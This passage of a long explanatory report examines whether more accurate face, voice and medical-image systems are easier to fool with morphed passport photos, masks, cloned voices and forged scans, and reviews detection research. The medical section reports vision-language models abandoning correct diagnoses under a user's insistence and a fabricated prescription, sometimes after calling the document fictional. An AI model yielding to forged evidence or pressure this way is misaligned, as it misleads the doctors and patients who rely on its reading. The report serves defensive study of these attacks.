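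The same experiment supports the simpler remedy of a stricter threshold. ArcFace's total fell from 0.76 to 0.28 without retraining when the researchers reduced the false match rate from the usual one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. On these photographs, ArcFace still rejected almost no genuine pairs at the stricter setting, so nearly all of the improvement came from rejecting morphs.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to real passports. Kessler and colleagues, whose photographs of each person were taken at longer intervals, judged that a stricter threshold could greatly reduce MagFace's vulnerability. For ArcFace and the commercial systems, the scores of morphs and genuine pairs overlapped too much, so stricter thresholds would turn away many more honest travellers. Kessler and colleagues also warn that a forger could spend time perfecting a single morph, while researchers make thousands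 automatically. The share of morphs accepted also varies greatly between laboratories. *TetraLoss* found that ArcFace accepted about three quarters of morphs made from FRGC photographs, while the Idiap team found that it accepted about 12% of different morphs made from the same collection.

General progress in face recognition doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In May 2026, Ngan showed results for five leading companies at a workshop covered in Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Over seven years, their miss rates on ordinary photographs had fallen markedly, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

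This trend is weaker evidence than the comparisons between systems for the claim that accuracy increases vulnerability to morphs. If each gain in accuracy let in more morphs, the companies' vulnerability should have risen over those seven years, but Ngan reported no general rise. This may be because the best systems already accepted most morphs when the period began, as the commercial systems did in Kessler and colleagues' tests. If so, upgrading from a poor system to a good one may help forgers a lot, while later upgrades make little difference. In the forger's formula, too, further upgrades make little difference once r is close to 1.

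### Detecting the blend

An agency that can't take every applicant's photograph itself can install software that looks for morphs. A single-image detector checks only the submitted photograph for traces of blending, such as inconsistent skin texture or odd edges around the iris. A two-image detector compares that photograph with a trusted one of the same person, usually the live picture from a border gate.

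Single-image detectors can check a photograph when an applicant first submits it, before there is a live picture to compare it with. Their weakness is that they learn the traces of particular morphing methods. In Ngan and colleagues' 2020 tests, such detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to give one false alarm per 100 genuine photographs. The one exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of morphs made with techniques from the same university. Printing and scanning also alter an image, and most of the detectors classified scanned photographs as morphs whether they were or not. This matters to passport offices that accept applications by post.

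Two-image detectors work better on unfamiliar morphs. Ngan and Grother attribute this to the detectors' use of face recognition, which lets them compare identities instead of searching for traces of one morphing method. Better recognition can therefore help catch morphs as well as admit them. When Kessler and colleagues built the same detector on MagFace instead of the less accurate ArcFace, false alarms fell by about half at a setting that missed 10% of morphs. In NIST's tests, the MagFace version did better on some photographs and settings but not on others.

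When NIST announced the 2025 guide, it relayed Ngan's view that detection had improved dramatically in recent years, and NIST's results support this. Ngan and colleagues tracked detectors on 323 high-quality morphs, allowing one false alarm in 100. In September 2019, all four available detectors missed every morph. Two years later the best still missed 98.5%, but by November 2022 a two-image detector from the German company secunet missed only 35.7%. At the 2026 workshop, Ngan said that a leading two-image detector would miss roughly 28% at the same false alarm rate. The 2022 and 2026 figures may come from different sets of morphs, so they don't give an exact rate of progress.

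Detection might be enough to offset the added risk from better recognition. In Kessler and colleagues' tests, moving from ArcFace to MagFace raised the share of accepted morphs from 27% to 72%. If a detector then caught 72% of the accepted morphs, about 20% of all morphs would get through, fewer than before the upgrade. This calculation combines separate tests and assumes that officers stop everyone the detector correctly flags. It also assumes that the morphs which fool face recognition are no harder to detect than others, which is doubtful because Kessler and colleagues found that morphs of people with similar faces were better at fooling both recognition systems and detectors.

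False alarms are another obstacle. If one photograph in 10,000 were a morph, then in a million photographs the detector would catch 72 of the 100 morphs and wrongly flag about 10,000 genuine photographs, or nearly 140 for every morph it caught. Stricter settings reduce false alarms, but the detector may then catch no morphs at all. In 2022, two-image detection missed every morph when NIST allowed only one false alarm in 1,000. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the evaluation's results page, now ranks detectors at three false alarms in 1,000. Ngan suggested that agencies begin by running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards. That would help them learn how common morphs are, but it wouldn't stop anyone at the gate.

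### What NIST advises agencies to do

Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set a detector according to the risk they face and the staff they have. A passport office that expects few morphs might limit false alarms to the number its reviewers can investigate each day. An office that takes applications remotely might flag more people and ask them to come in.

At a gate, a morph detector wrongly flags some genuine travellers, in addition to those whom face recognition already rejects. One option in the guide is to make face recognition slightly less strict, so that the total number of genuine travellers stopped stays manageable. This may let in more ordinary impostors. An agency could also skip morph detection for passports from countries that take applicants' photographs live.

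After a flag, an officer can investigate by looking for traces of blending and comparing moles, scars and ears in the passport and live photographs, although cosmetics or surgery can explain some differences. The officer can also check any fingerprints stored in the passport. The guide also treats an intermediate face recognition score, like the 0.5 in the earlier example, as a possible sign of a morph. But a genuine photograph from ten years ago can also produce a low score, so the officer needs to know when the passport was issued and what scores are normal for photographs of that age.

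Passport offices may already have software that searches their whole database for a face, which can also help detect morphs. A photograph that strongly resembles two people on file deserves a closer look. In a 2022 report, NIST tested this with databases of 1.6 million people. The best method detected 83% of morphs when the applicant was renewing a passport and the database held several of their earlier photographs. It wasn't effective for first-time applicants whose faces weren't in the database.

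### Would telling twins apart solve the problem?

NIST hopes that special morph detectors will become unnecessary. At the 2026 workshop, it suggested that if developers focus on "the twins problem", then "the morphing problem may naturally ..." *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* similarly argued in 2020 that a system that can distinguish similar but subtly different people should also be able to reject a morph. If so, the paradox may be temporary, lasting only while systems can tell strangers apart but not near-copies.

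A simplified model shows why this might work. Treat each face as a point, with similar faces close together, and assume that a morph lies halfway between its contributors. If two unrelated people are 10 units apart, their morph is 5 units from each. If twins are 4 units apart, a system that tells them apart must reject any face 4 or more units from the passport photograph, so it will also reject the unrelated pair's morph. But a morph of the twins is only 2 units from each, so the system still accepts it.

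Morphs of people who look alike matter because forgers can choose accomplices who resemble them. *Vulnerability of Face Morphing Attacks* (2023) tested morphs of real lookalikes and of identical twins, and both kinds fooled face recognition more than ordinary morphs did. Morphs of lookalikes were more effective than morphs of twins, which the simplified picture doesn't explain.

Ageing also limits how strict the threshold can be. If ten years of ageing moves an honest traveller's face by 5 units, a system that rejects everything beyond 4 will turn that traveller away. Instead of tightening the threshold, developers would have to find features that differ between twins but stay stable as a person ages.

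## Copied faces and voices shown to verification systems

A forger can attack a verification system's sensor by holding another person's picture up to a camera or playing a synthetic voice down a phone line. Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017) found in *Deeply Vulnerable* that more accurate face recognition systems generally accepted more copied faces. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *To what extent can ASV systems naturally defend against spoofing attacks?* that more accurate voice verifiers resisted synthetic speech better. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the two teams measured different things.

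### Pictures held up to a camera

Mohammadi and colleagues tested three neural networks (FaceNet, LightCNN and VGG-Face), a commercial product called ROC-SDK, and ISV, an older method that uses image features designed by engineers. The attacks came from three public collections of videos showing either printed photographs or screens displaying photographs and videos. Every copy showed the person the attacker claimed to be. The table gives the combined results for all three collections, at a threshold meant to give a false match rate of 0.1%.

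| System | Genuine attempts rejected | Copies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.5% | 99.8% |
| LightCNN | 1.7% | 99.6% |
| VGG-Face | 3.8% | 92.7% |
| ROC-SDK | 6.7% | 84.5% |
| ISV | 45.0% | 36.1% |

Systems that rejected fewer genuine users accepted more copies. But ISV's resistance to copies, like DeepFace's resistance to morphs, is of little practical use. Most of it came from one collection with six kinds of lighting, and ISV accepted 82% and 95% of copies on the other two collections.

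The ranking also changes with the threshold. At a second threshold, which roughly balances false matches against false non-matches, ISV accepted 94.4% of copies and ROC-SDK accepted 87.8%, although ROC-SDK was more accurate on ordinary faces.

Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the networks' vulnerability to learned tolerance. The slight blur, glare or odd colour of a copy may resemble the effects of dim light or a poor camera, which a network has learned to ignore. Consistent with this, the neural networks gave copies and live faces more similar scores than ISV or ROC-SDK did. But the researchers didn't train a less tolerant version of the same network to see whether it would reject more copies, so this explanation remains an inference. ROC-SDK's lower figure may have a different cause. The software failed to process some images, and the researchers suspect that it filters out poor-quality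 ones, including some copies.

### When the copy is imperfect

In *Spoofing Deep Face Recognition with Custom Silicone Masks* (2018), the same researchers, Bhattacharjee, Mohammadi and Marcel, tested the three neural networks on masks of six people. A special-effects company made the masks for about $4,000 each. This time the most accurate network, FaceNet, accepted the smallest share of the masks, at 22.6%. LightCNN accepted 42.1% and VGG-Face 57.9%.

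The thresholds weren't equally strict, which may explain part of the difference. VGG-Face wrongly matched 4.2% of strangers and FaceNet matched none. The masks were also less convincing than photographs. On all three networks, they tended to score above strangers and below the real person, as the morph did in the passport example. In that example, the more accurate system let the morph in because the operator had lowered the threshold. When a copy scores in this range, greater accuracy can help either the forger or the operator, depending on the threshold.

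A stricter match threshold can stop some masks. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of silicone masks in which the worse of two commercial systems accepted 28.2% of the masks at a false match rate of 0.1%, but the systems stopped the masks at 0.01%. A stricter threshold does little against a copy that scores as high as the live person. Ibsen and colleagues also report that two face recognition systems accepted about 99% of faces printed on T-shirts, in a scenario where the attacker may know the reference photograph. Their review of earlier work on prints and replays supports the claim that better face recognition is more prone to attack.

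### Synthetic voices

A voice verifier compares a new recording with one the user made when enrolling. Jung and colleagues tested eight verifiers, ranging from a statistical method that predates deep learning to recent neural networks, against 29 systems that produce fake speech. Some of these systems read text aloud in the target's voice, and others convert another person's speech into that voice. The fakes came from the 2015 and 2019 rounds of ASVspoof, a series of public challenges on detecting fake speech.

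Jung and colleagues measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system's false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. The usual version tests the system on genuine users and strangers. For the spoof version, they replaced the strangers with fakes of the genuine users' voices.

Between the oldest verifier and the newest, the usual error rate, measured on strangers, fell from 13.00% to 0.60%, a factor of more than 20. The spoof error rate, measured on fakes, fell from 36.71% to 11.16%, a factor of about three. Nobody had trained these verifiers to reject fakes, so better recognition did bring some protection, though much less than the gain in ordinary accuracy might suggest.

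The fakes were improving too. Verifiers made more errors on fakes from newer systems, and Jung and colleagues conclude that speech generation is advancing far faster than verification. The two rates are hard to compare, but the test probably makes the verifiers look better than they are, because all the fakes date from 2019 or earlier and several of the verifiers are newer.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used more recent fakes in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They tested the verifier ECAPA-TDNN, a design also among Jung's eight, against three openly available voice-cloning systems. At a threshold meant to let in only one stranger in 10,000, the verifier accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the recordings from the three systems. Hong and colleagues present this as a weakness of commercial products, but they describe training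 the verifier themselves. Because they tested only one verifier, it isn't clear whether a less accurate one would have accepted more clones or fewer.

### Why the results for faces and voices might differ

Which verifier resists copies better can depend on the measure. Suppose a cloned voice scores 0.5 on both an old and a new verifier, like the morph in the passport example, and the operator again sets the threshold at 0.6 on the old one and 0.3 on the new one. Only the new verifier accepts the clone. But if genuine users score from 0.3 to 0.9 on the old verifier and above 0.7 on the new one, the new verifier's spoof equal error rate is zero, because a threshold of 0.6 would separate clones from genuine users perfectly. The new verifier is better by Jung's measure but worse by the face study's, which counts the copies accepted at a threshold chosen without regard to copies.

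This can't be the whole explanation, because in the face study the copies' scores overlapped more with live faces' scores on the neural networks than on ISV or ROC-SDK. No threshold would have fully separated the two sets of scores.

A second possibility is that the outcome depends on how much of the real person the copy preserves. A sharp photograph shows the right person's features, so being better at recognising people doesn't help a system reject it. Synthetic speech is an imitation, and a better verifier is more likely to detect small errors in the voice. The silicone masks were also imitations, and the best network was also the best at rejecting them.

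Fake speech assembled from pieces of real recordings fits the same pattern. Jung and colleagues found this old technique the hardest for verifiers to resist. In *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), it raised one verifier's equal error rate from 2.43% to over 60%. A rate above 50% means the fakes tended to score higher than genuine recordings. Blended passport photographs were likewise more effective than most computer-generated ones, probably because they kept pixels from both people.

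This explanation is still conjecture. Playing recordings of real speakers to Jung's eight verifiers would test it directly, but the study didn't include this. If the explanation is right, the newer verifiers should accept at least as many of those recordings as the older ones do.

Learned tolerance alone doesn't explain the difference, because voice verifiers learn it too. Jung's neural verifiers learned from celebrity clips on YouTube, with added noise and echo. Tolerance helps a forger only when the flaws in a copy resemble the differences a system has learned to ignore. Screen glare may resemble bad lighting more closely than an unnatural voice resembles a noisy room, but neither study tested this.

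The results also depend on which systems and attacks were tested. Jung's verifiers ranged from poor to excellent, and that study's results average over many crude fakes. The three neural networks in the face study were already good and accepted nearly every copy, so greater accuracy could hardly have made them more vulnerable.

### Liveness checks

A verifier decides whose face or voice it has received, but checking whether a live person produced it usually requires a separate component. For faces, this is a liveness check, or presentation attack detection, which looks for signs of a copy, such as the interference patterns that can appear when a camera films a screen. For voices, *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) argues that verifiers can be so vulnerable to fakes that they must include a countermeasure, essentially a detector of synthetic speech.

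Like a morph detector, a liveness check can miss an attack or reject a genuine user. Researchers often summarise the two errors as an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where both are equal. If it is 12.5%, the check misses one attack in eight and rejects one genuine user in eight. A bank that wanted to reject fewer customers would have to loosen the setting and miss more attacks.

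Even a weak liveness check can matter more than the choice of verifier. In the face study, FaceNet accepted 99.8% of copies and ROC-SDK accepted 84.5%. If a liveness check caught 16% of the copies that FaceNet accepted, fewer would get through than with ROC-SDK alone. In the forger's formula, r is close to 1 for a good photograph, so security depends almost entirely on d.

Teams that build voice systems seem to have reached a similar conclusion. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of the ASVspoof challenge, which had 53 teams. One of its two tasks was to build a voice verifier that also rejects fakes. The leading entries combined one or two ordinary verifiers with three to twelve spoof detectors.

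General skill at processing sound isn't enough to detect fakes. In *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that take in both sound and text. The models performed near chance at accepting only genuine speech from the right person until the researchers trained them for that task.

With such training, however, better perception can improve detection. In ASVspoof 5, some entries could use large speech models pretrained on outside data, while others were limited to a set of permitted recordings. On a weighted measure of errors where zero is perfect, the best combined system scored 0.07 with outside data and 0.28 without.

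### Attacks that weren't in the training data

Detectors do much worse on fakes from generators they were not trained on. Hong and colleagues trained a speech detector that had an equal error rate of 0.83% on fakes from the cloning systems it had learned from. On a small set of 326 recordings, with fakes from eight other speech generators, the rate was 24.84%. They conclude that the detector had mostly memorised the traces of particular generators. Recording conditions may also have contributed, since background noise alone raised the rate on familiar fakes to 16.24%. Training on noisy recordings reduced that to 2.55%.

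Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in four of the five best detectors from one part of ASVspoof 5. On the challenge's own data, which included attacks absent from the training set, their equal error rates were between 3.3% and 4.3%. On five other datasets, the rates exceeded 10% in all but one case and reached 26.6%.

*WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer challenge, WildSpoof, that uses speech recorded outside controlled conditions. Using such speech doesn't guarantee that detectors will work everywhere. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) reports on an entry whose detector had an equal error rate of 0.16% on the collection its developers used for training. The full system's weighted error score was 0.04 on that collection but 0.40 on ASVspoof 5 data.

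Old methods can produce attacks that are unfamiliar to a detector. For ASVspoof 5 detectors with restricted training data, the hardest fakes to spot came from an old system that joins pieces of recorded speech, though the same fakes were among the easiest to spot for detectors built on large pretrained models. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) also reports trouble with this system, and with several attacks designed to mislead detectors or verifiers. It suggests that such fakes may leave fewer stable traces, or contain cues that overlap with those that identify the speaker.

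A detector that separates real speech from fake very well can still fail if its operator chooses the wrong threshold. One ASVspoof 5 entry had the best separation in its category, but it would have classified every recording the same way at the threshold the organisers had set in advance. A simple rescaling of its scores greatly reduced the problem. The equal error rate does not reveal this kind of failure, because researchers calculate it after they know which recordings were fake.

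Face checks have similar trouble with new materials. The best of five existing liveness methods had an equal error rate of about 12.5% on the T-shirt attacks. Ibsen and colleagues consider this typical of current methods facing an unknown kind of attack. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) adds another material, stretchable cloth printed with a face, and criticises existing test collections for covering too few materials, devices and filming conditions.

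One remedy is to collect evidence beyond the face image. Ibsen and colleagues compared the position of the face with that of the whole body, which perfectly separated genuine users from attackers using faces printed on T-shirts in their tests. This method wouldn't catch a picture held in front of the attacker's own face, so they suggest combining it with ordinary liveness checks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a thermal camera to detect silicone masks, which are usually cooler than skin, and got an equal error rate of 7.5%. Glasses made some genuine faces look cold, and a mask warms up if worn for long enough.

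### Remote identity checks

A bank that verifies customers through their own phones has less control over the sensor. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) distinguishes presentation attacks from digital injection, in which an attacker feeds a recording or synthetic video into the system instead of showing something to the camera. A liveness check designed to detect paper or screen glare may not flag such a video. The paper criticises single-image checks for detecting only visual flaws and not verifying that the person was in front of the camera. Device attestation, a kind of proof of origin, addresses that gap more directly.

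None of the face experiments above used injected video, so they don't show whether more accurate face recognition would make injection more effective. The voice experiments are a closer parallel, because the researchers gave the fakes directly to the verifiers as audio files. If injected video behaves like synthetic speech, better recognition would protect somewhat against poor imitations, but less as the imitations improve.

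## Fabricated medical scans and prescriptions

A radiologist usually sees a scan as a file on a screen and has to take its origin largely on trust, like a bank that receives video from a customer's phone. Researchers have tested doctors and AI models with fabricated scans, and AI models with a fabricated prescription. The forgeries often worked, even on readers who were very good at interpreting genuine scans. But nobody seems to have tested directly whether more accurate diagnostic models are easier to deceive.

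### Who might forge a scan

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) lists many possible motives for tampering with medical scans. People could add an injury to their own scans to claim on an insurance policy. An intruder in a hospital's network could add a tumour to a politician's scan to end a candidacy, or alter a few scans and demand money to reveal which ones. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), Mickael Tordjman, a doctor and researcher at Mount Sinai in New York, worries that people could use fabricated fractures in lawsuits. In Diagnostic Imaging (2026), he also mentions Munchausen syndrome, in which people fake illness.

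These are all fears rather than reported cases. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) calls such manipulations "not merely hypothetical", but lists what forgers could do instead of describing a fraud.

In a covert security test, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered CT scans inside a working hospital's network. The network didn't encrypt the scans, and the software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that encryption was "not common practice". A quick search also turned up 1,849 medical image servers that anyone could reach from the internet. These findings date from 2019, and hospitals may have improved their security since.

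A second test might expose a false tumour before anyone operates. But Mirsky and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a candidate to step down may only need to frighten them.

### Tampered CT scans in 2019

Mirsky and colleagues trained neural networks to add lung cancer to CT scans or erase it. They asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to diagnose 80 scans without telling them that 60 were forged. They gave the same scans to a cancer-screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017. On the 20 untouched scans, the model classified every patient correctly and the radiologists made one mistake between them.

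The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and judged 94% of those with erased tumours to be healthy. The researchers reported that the model failed on 100% of the forgeries. Their detailed results give lower figures for erased tumours, about 90% for the radiologists and 87% for the model. The radiologists thought a third of the added cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy.

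The researchers then explained the attack to the radiologists and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with erased ones. The warning may have helped more with added tumours because they give a suspicious radiologist something to inspect.

When the researchers made cruder forgeries by using a simple program to paste real tumours into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fakes but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. Skilled readers may therefore resist poor imitations, as the better voice verifiers did. The study can't show whether accuracy made anyone easier to fool, because all four readers were almost equally accurate on genuine scans.

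### Synthetic X-rays that radiologists read correctly

Tordjman and colleagues published a larger study in *Radiology* in March 2026. Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints the abstract, which describes three phases. In the first, the radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays and diagnosed them, not knowing that OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated 77 of them. When the researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, seven of the 17 said some images were AI-generated.

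Those seven are the 41% in the press release. That figure is the share of radiologists who became suspicious, not the share of fakes they caught. A radiologist who suspected one image would count as much as one who spotted dozens, so the figure doesn't show how many fakes went unnoticed.

After learning that some images were synthetic, the radiologists distinguished real images from fake ones with 75% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no measurable difference. On a separate set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by the specialised image generator RoentGen, average accuracy was 70%.

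Four AI models, all from 2025 or earlier, did the same sorting task, with accuracies between roughly 57% and 85% on the first set. GPT-4o scored highest on the fakes it had generated, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came close at 83%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored below 60%. OpenAI's models may have had an advantage because the fakes came from an OpenAI model, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model perceives X-rays most accurately.

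*Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, in the urgent-care journal JUCM, reports that radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images. A "correct" diagnosis of a fake X-ray means that the radiologist saw the fracture it depicts, although no patient has that fracture. A forger would want this result, so diagnosing the images accurately gave no protection.

The value of r in the forger's formula was therefore already about 0.92, and even a perfect reader would raise the forger's expected takings, before costs, by only about 9%.

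Several radiologists together may catch far more fakes than one. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), individual radiologists identified 74% of synthetic X-rays and 86% of real ones, but when they voted, their overall accuracy rose to 96.7%. However, the synthetic images came from an earlier generator, and voting requires several radiologists to read every image.

People also struggle to detect forged medical paperwork. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (2026), participants caught only 125 of 348 altered doctors' notes (35.9%), even though they knew that some notes might have been altered with AI.

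### A prescription that contradicts the scan

AI models can notice that a document is worthless and still follow it. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested four small, openly available vision-language models on 400 yes/no questions about real scans, such as whether both kidneys were visible. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite answer for up to ten turns. In half of the conversations, the user also attached a fabricated prescription with the wrong answer in its "Diagnosis" field. The model could look at the scan again at any point.

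The researchers used three scripts with different claims of authority and two sets of instructions, one of which said that all documents were synthetic. This produced 19,200 conversations. When the models were not told the documents were synthetic, they gave 6,488 correct first answers and abandoned 80.1% of them.

That figure combines conversations with and without the prescription, which had nearly the same rates (80.7% and 79.4%). But the prescription had opposite effects on different models, which the averages don't show. The table gives the results without the notice.

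| Model | First answers correct | Correct answers abandoned, words only | Correct answers abandoned, with prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61% | 86.6% | 93.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69% | 71.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72% | 62.4% | 45.8% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 68% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The prescription made Qwen2.5-VL-7B more likely to abandon a correct answer and Qwen3-VL-8B less likely. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the prescription prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to re-examine the image. When this model's first answer was wrong and the prescription matched it, the model often switched to the right answer. However, the prescription was always wrong and each question had only two answers, so a model that simply contradicted the prescription would have produced the same pattern. Including some correct prescriptions would distinguish the two explanations.

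In 915 of the 3,232 conversations with a prescription (28.3%), a model rejected the document as evidence while keeping its correct answer. In 40% of those conversations, the model later switched to the wrong answer. The share was 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Some replies contradicted themselves. In one, Qwen3-VL-8B called the prescription's diagnosis a "fictional placeholder" and said that the scan clearly showed both kidneys, but still answered "No".

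The forger's formula holds only if a forgery fails whenever the model spots it. If the model expresses doubt about a document but follows it anyway, the forgery still succeeds. A company testing its software should therefore count the forgeries that fail to change a decision, not the replies that express doubt.

Telling the models in advance that documents were synthetic had mixed effects. The largest improvement was in Qwen3-VL-8B, in conversations where the user cited specialists but attached no prescription. There, the notice reduced the share of correct answers the model abandoned from 77.8% to 47.3%. When the user also attached a prescription, the share fell only from 50.4% to 45.4%. With a different script and the prescription attached, the notice raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share from 89.4% to 99.6%. The notice also stated that no real patient was involved, so it isn't clear which part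 of it mattered.

The most accurate model gave in least often, the opposite of what the morphing attack paradox suggests. But MedGemma-4B was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and almost always gave in. Four models are also too few to establish a trend. The prescription was crude, with placeholder names for the doctor and patient, and a realistic one might be harder to reject.

Timing may matter too. Ahmed and colleagues cite work by Ping and colleagues, who found that fabricated written sources made models more likely to agree with a user when the sources came with the question, but less likely when they came after the model had answered. An insurance claimant would normally send the documents with the claim, so these experiments may understate the danger for insurers.

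### When the record outweighs the image

Text can also override visual evidence when a model's task is to detect forgeries. *Text Over Image* (Chiu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 vision-language models could tell real chest X-rays and skin photographs from fake ones. Each image came with a short patient record, and the researchers added a line to the record naming the image's source. When the line named an AI editing tool, accuracy on authentic images fell by an average of 61.1 percentage points. In one set of chest X-rays, MedGemma-27B, a larger version of the medical model above, went from recognising 97.6% of genuine images to recognising none.

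If hospitals kept reliable records of AI editing, a careful reader would give such a label a lot of weight. But in this test the label was false, and nothing in the file established who had written it. Anyone able to edit the record could make a genuine scan look fake, and someone might do so to discredit an opponent's evidence in court.

A forger would prefer a label that names a hospital. On average, such a label made little difference, partly because many models already accepted most of the fakes. But it led models to accept between 46% and 75% of the fakes they had caught without it, depending on the image collection. These percentages are based on a small number of fakes, so they are less certain than the result for authentic images.

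Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL did much worse than the 8-billion version when authentic images carried the AI label. In the InternVL-3.5 family, however, the larger model did better on chest X-rays. Size is only a rough guide to how well a model reads images, but these results don't support the idea that capability alone solves the problem.

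Instructing a model to ignore the source line barely helped, while removing the misleading text worked far better. Chiu and colleagues retested MedGemma-27B on the authentic images it had misjudged because of the AI label. With the instruction, it got between 2% and 28% of them right, depending on the collection. When it judged the same images without any record, it got 92% to 97% right. But many of the models still missed most fakes when they saw only the image.

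### Training a detector

Specialised training helps much more. For MedForge, Chen and colleagues collected 30,000 genuine chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, and used ten AI image editors to make 60,000 forgeries with added or erased signs of disease. Their trained detector classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. When they left four of the editors out of its training, its accuracy was still 93.9%. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.2%, even with written hints about what to look for.

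Better general perception may still help once a model has such training. Chen and colleagues built their detector on Qwen3-VL-8B, and the same method applied to the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 93.2%.

Results on a researcher's own images may not carry over to a hospital. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a follow-up to MedForge, reports false alarms over the shape of the diaphragm, which varies naturally from person to person. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) say that work documents many false alarms on authentic images and poor performance on images from unfamiliar generators.

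Shahriyar and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own detector, which they set to flag about 5% of genuine X-rays from one collection. It caught 4,677 of 5,000 synthetic X-rays from a generator not used in its training, and wrongly flagged 110 of 2,297 genuine ones. At the same setting, it wrongly flagged 568 of 957 genuine X-rays (59.4%) from a different collection. An insurer that receives scans from many hospitals might face the same problem and have to investigate many honest claims.

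The researchers also tested what happens when the person submitting fakes has a capable model too. They used one to choose the 20 best-looking images from 1,000 synthetic X-rays. Of these, 17 passed an automated check of technical quality, compared with eight of 20 chosen at random. But only one of the model's choices passed both the quality check and the detector, compared with two of the random ones. In this small test, better perception helped the submitter pick convincing-looking X-rays but not escape detection.

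Even a perfect detector of synthetic images would miss some fraud. Shahriyar and colleagues stress that checks on the image can't establish that the claimed examination took place. A real X-ray of somebody else's broken arm would pass, which is one reason to want a signed record from the scanner.

### Are more accurate diagnostic models easier to deceive?

None of these studies shows whether better perception makes a system easier to exploit through fabricated inputs. Mirsky and colleagues tested a single diagnostic model. Tordjman's team asked AI models only whether images were fake, and the prescription study wasn't designed to compare models by accuracy.

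In the closest experiment, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Trick-or-Treat*) gave three leading models pairs of images, each combining a real chest X-ray with a synthetic photograph of the supposed patient. In matching pairs, both images suggested the same disease, such as an X-ray consistent with chickenpox pneumonia and a photograph of chickenpox blisters. In mismatched pairs, the photograph showed something unrelated, such as ordinary acne. The table gives the share of photographs in which a model described a medically significant finding that wasn't there.

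| Model | Matching pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.5% | 45.0% |

GPT-6 Astra made the fewest such errors when the images belonged together and the most when they didn't. A model that is good at combining evidence into one diagnosis might also be more easily misled by one false piece, because it reinterprets the rest to fit it. If so, a single forged scan could distort how the model reads genuine images of the same patient.

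That remains speculative. Each percentage comes from only 40 photographs, so chance could explain the differences between models on mismatched pairs. GPT-6 Astra also made the most errors of this kind when it saw the same photographs without an X-ray. And the X-rays were genuine, so the experiment didn't test forgeries.

By contrast, *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) reports that larger and medically trained models gave in somewhat less to patients' mistaken beliefs about their diagnosis. However, the patients in that study offered no forged documents, and medical training didn't protect MedGemma-4B from the fabricated prescription.

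A direct test would give the same forged scans to diagnostic models that differ in accuracy on genuine scans, and record how often each returns the diagnosis the forger wanted. Gains in accuracy would probably matter most among the least accurate models. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, the early vision-language model GPT-4V identified the disease or injury in only 35.2% of 230 emergency images. If such a model missed forged fractures as often as real ones, replacing it with one that reads 92% of scans correctly would multiply a forger's expected takings by about 2.6, unless checks for forgery also improved.

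The test should include scans with disease erased as well as scans with disease added, because accuracy may affect the two differently. Suppose someone with a tumour applies for life insurance and must submit a scan. A model that misses most tumours will probably pass the genuine scan, so the applicant has little reason to forge one. A more accurate model would find the tumour, so the applicant would gain more from erasing it, even if that model were no easier to fool.

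## Fake receipts and automatic expense approval

Software that reads receipts accurately may help forgers mainly because companies that trust it pay small claims without anyone looking at them. Accurate reading alone helps forgers little, since clerks could already read forged receipts.

### The path of a claim

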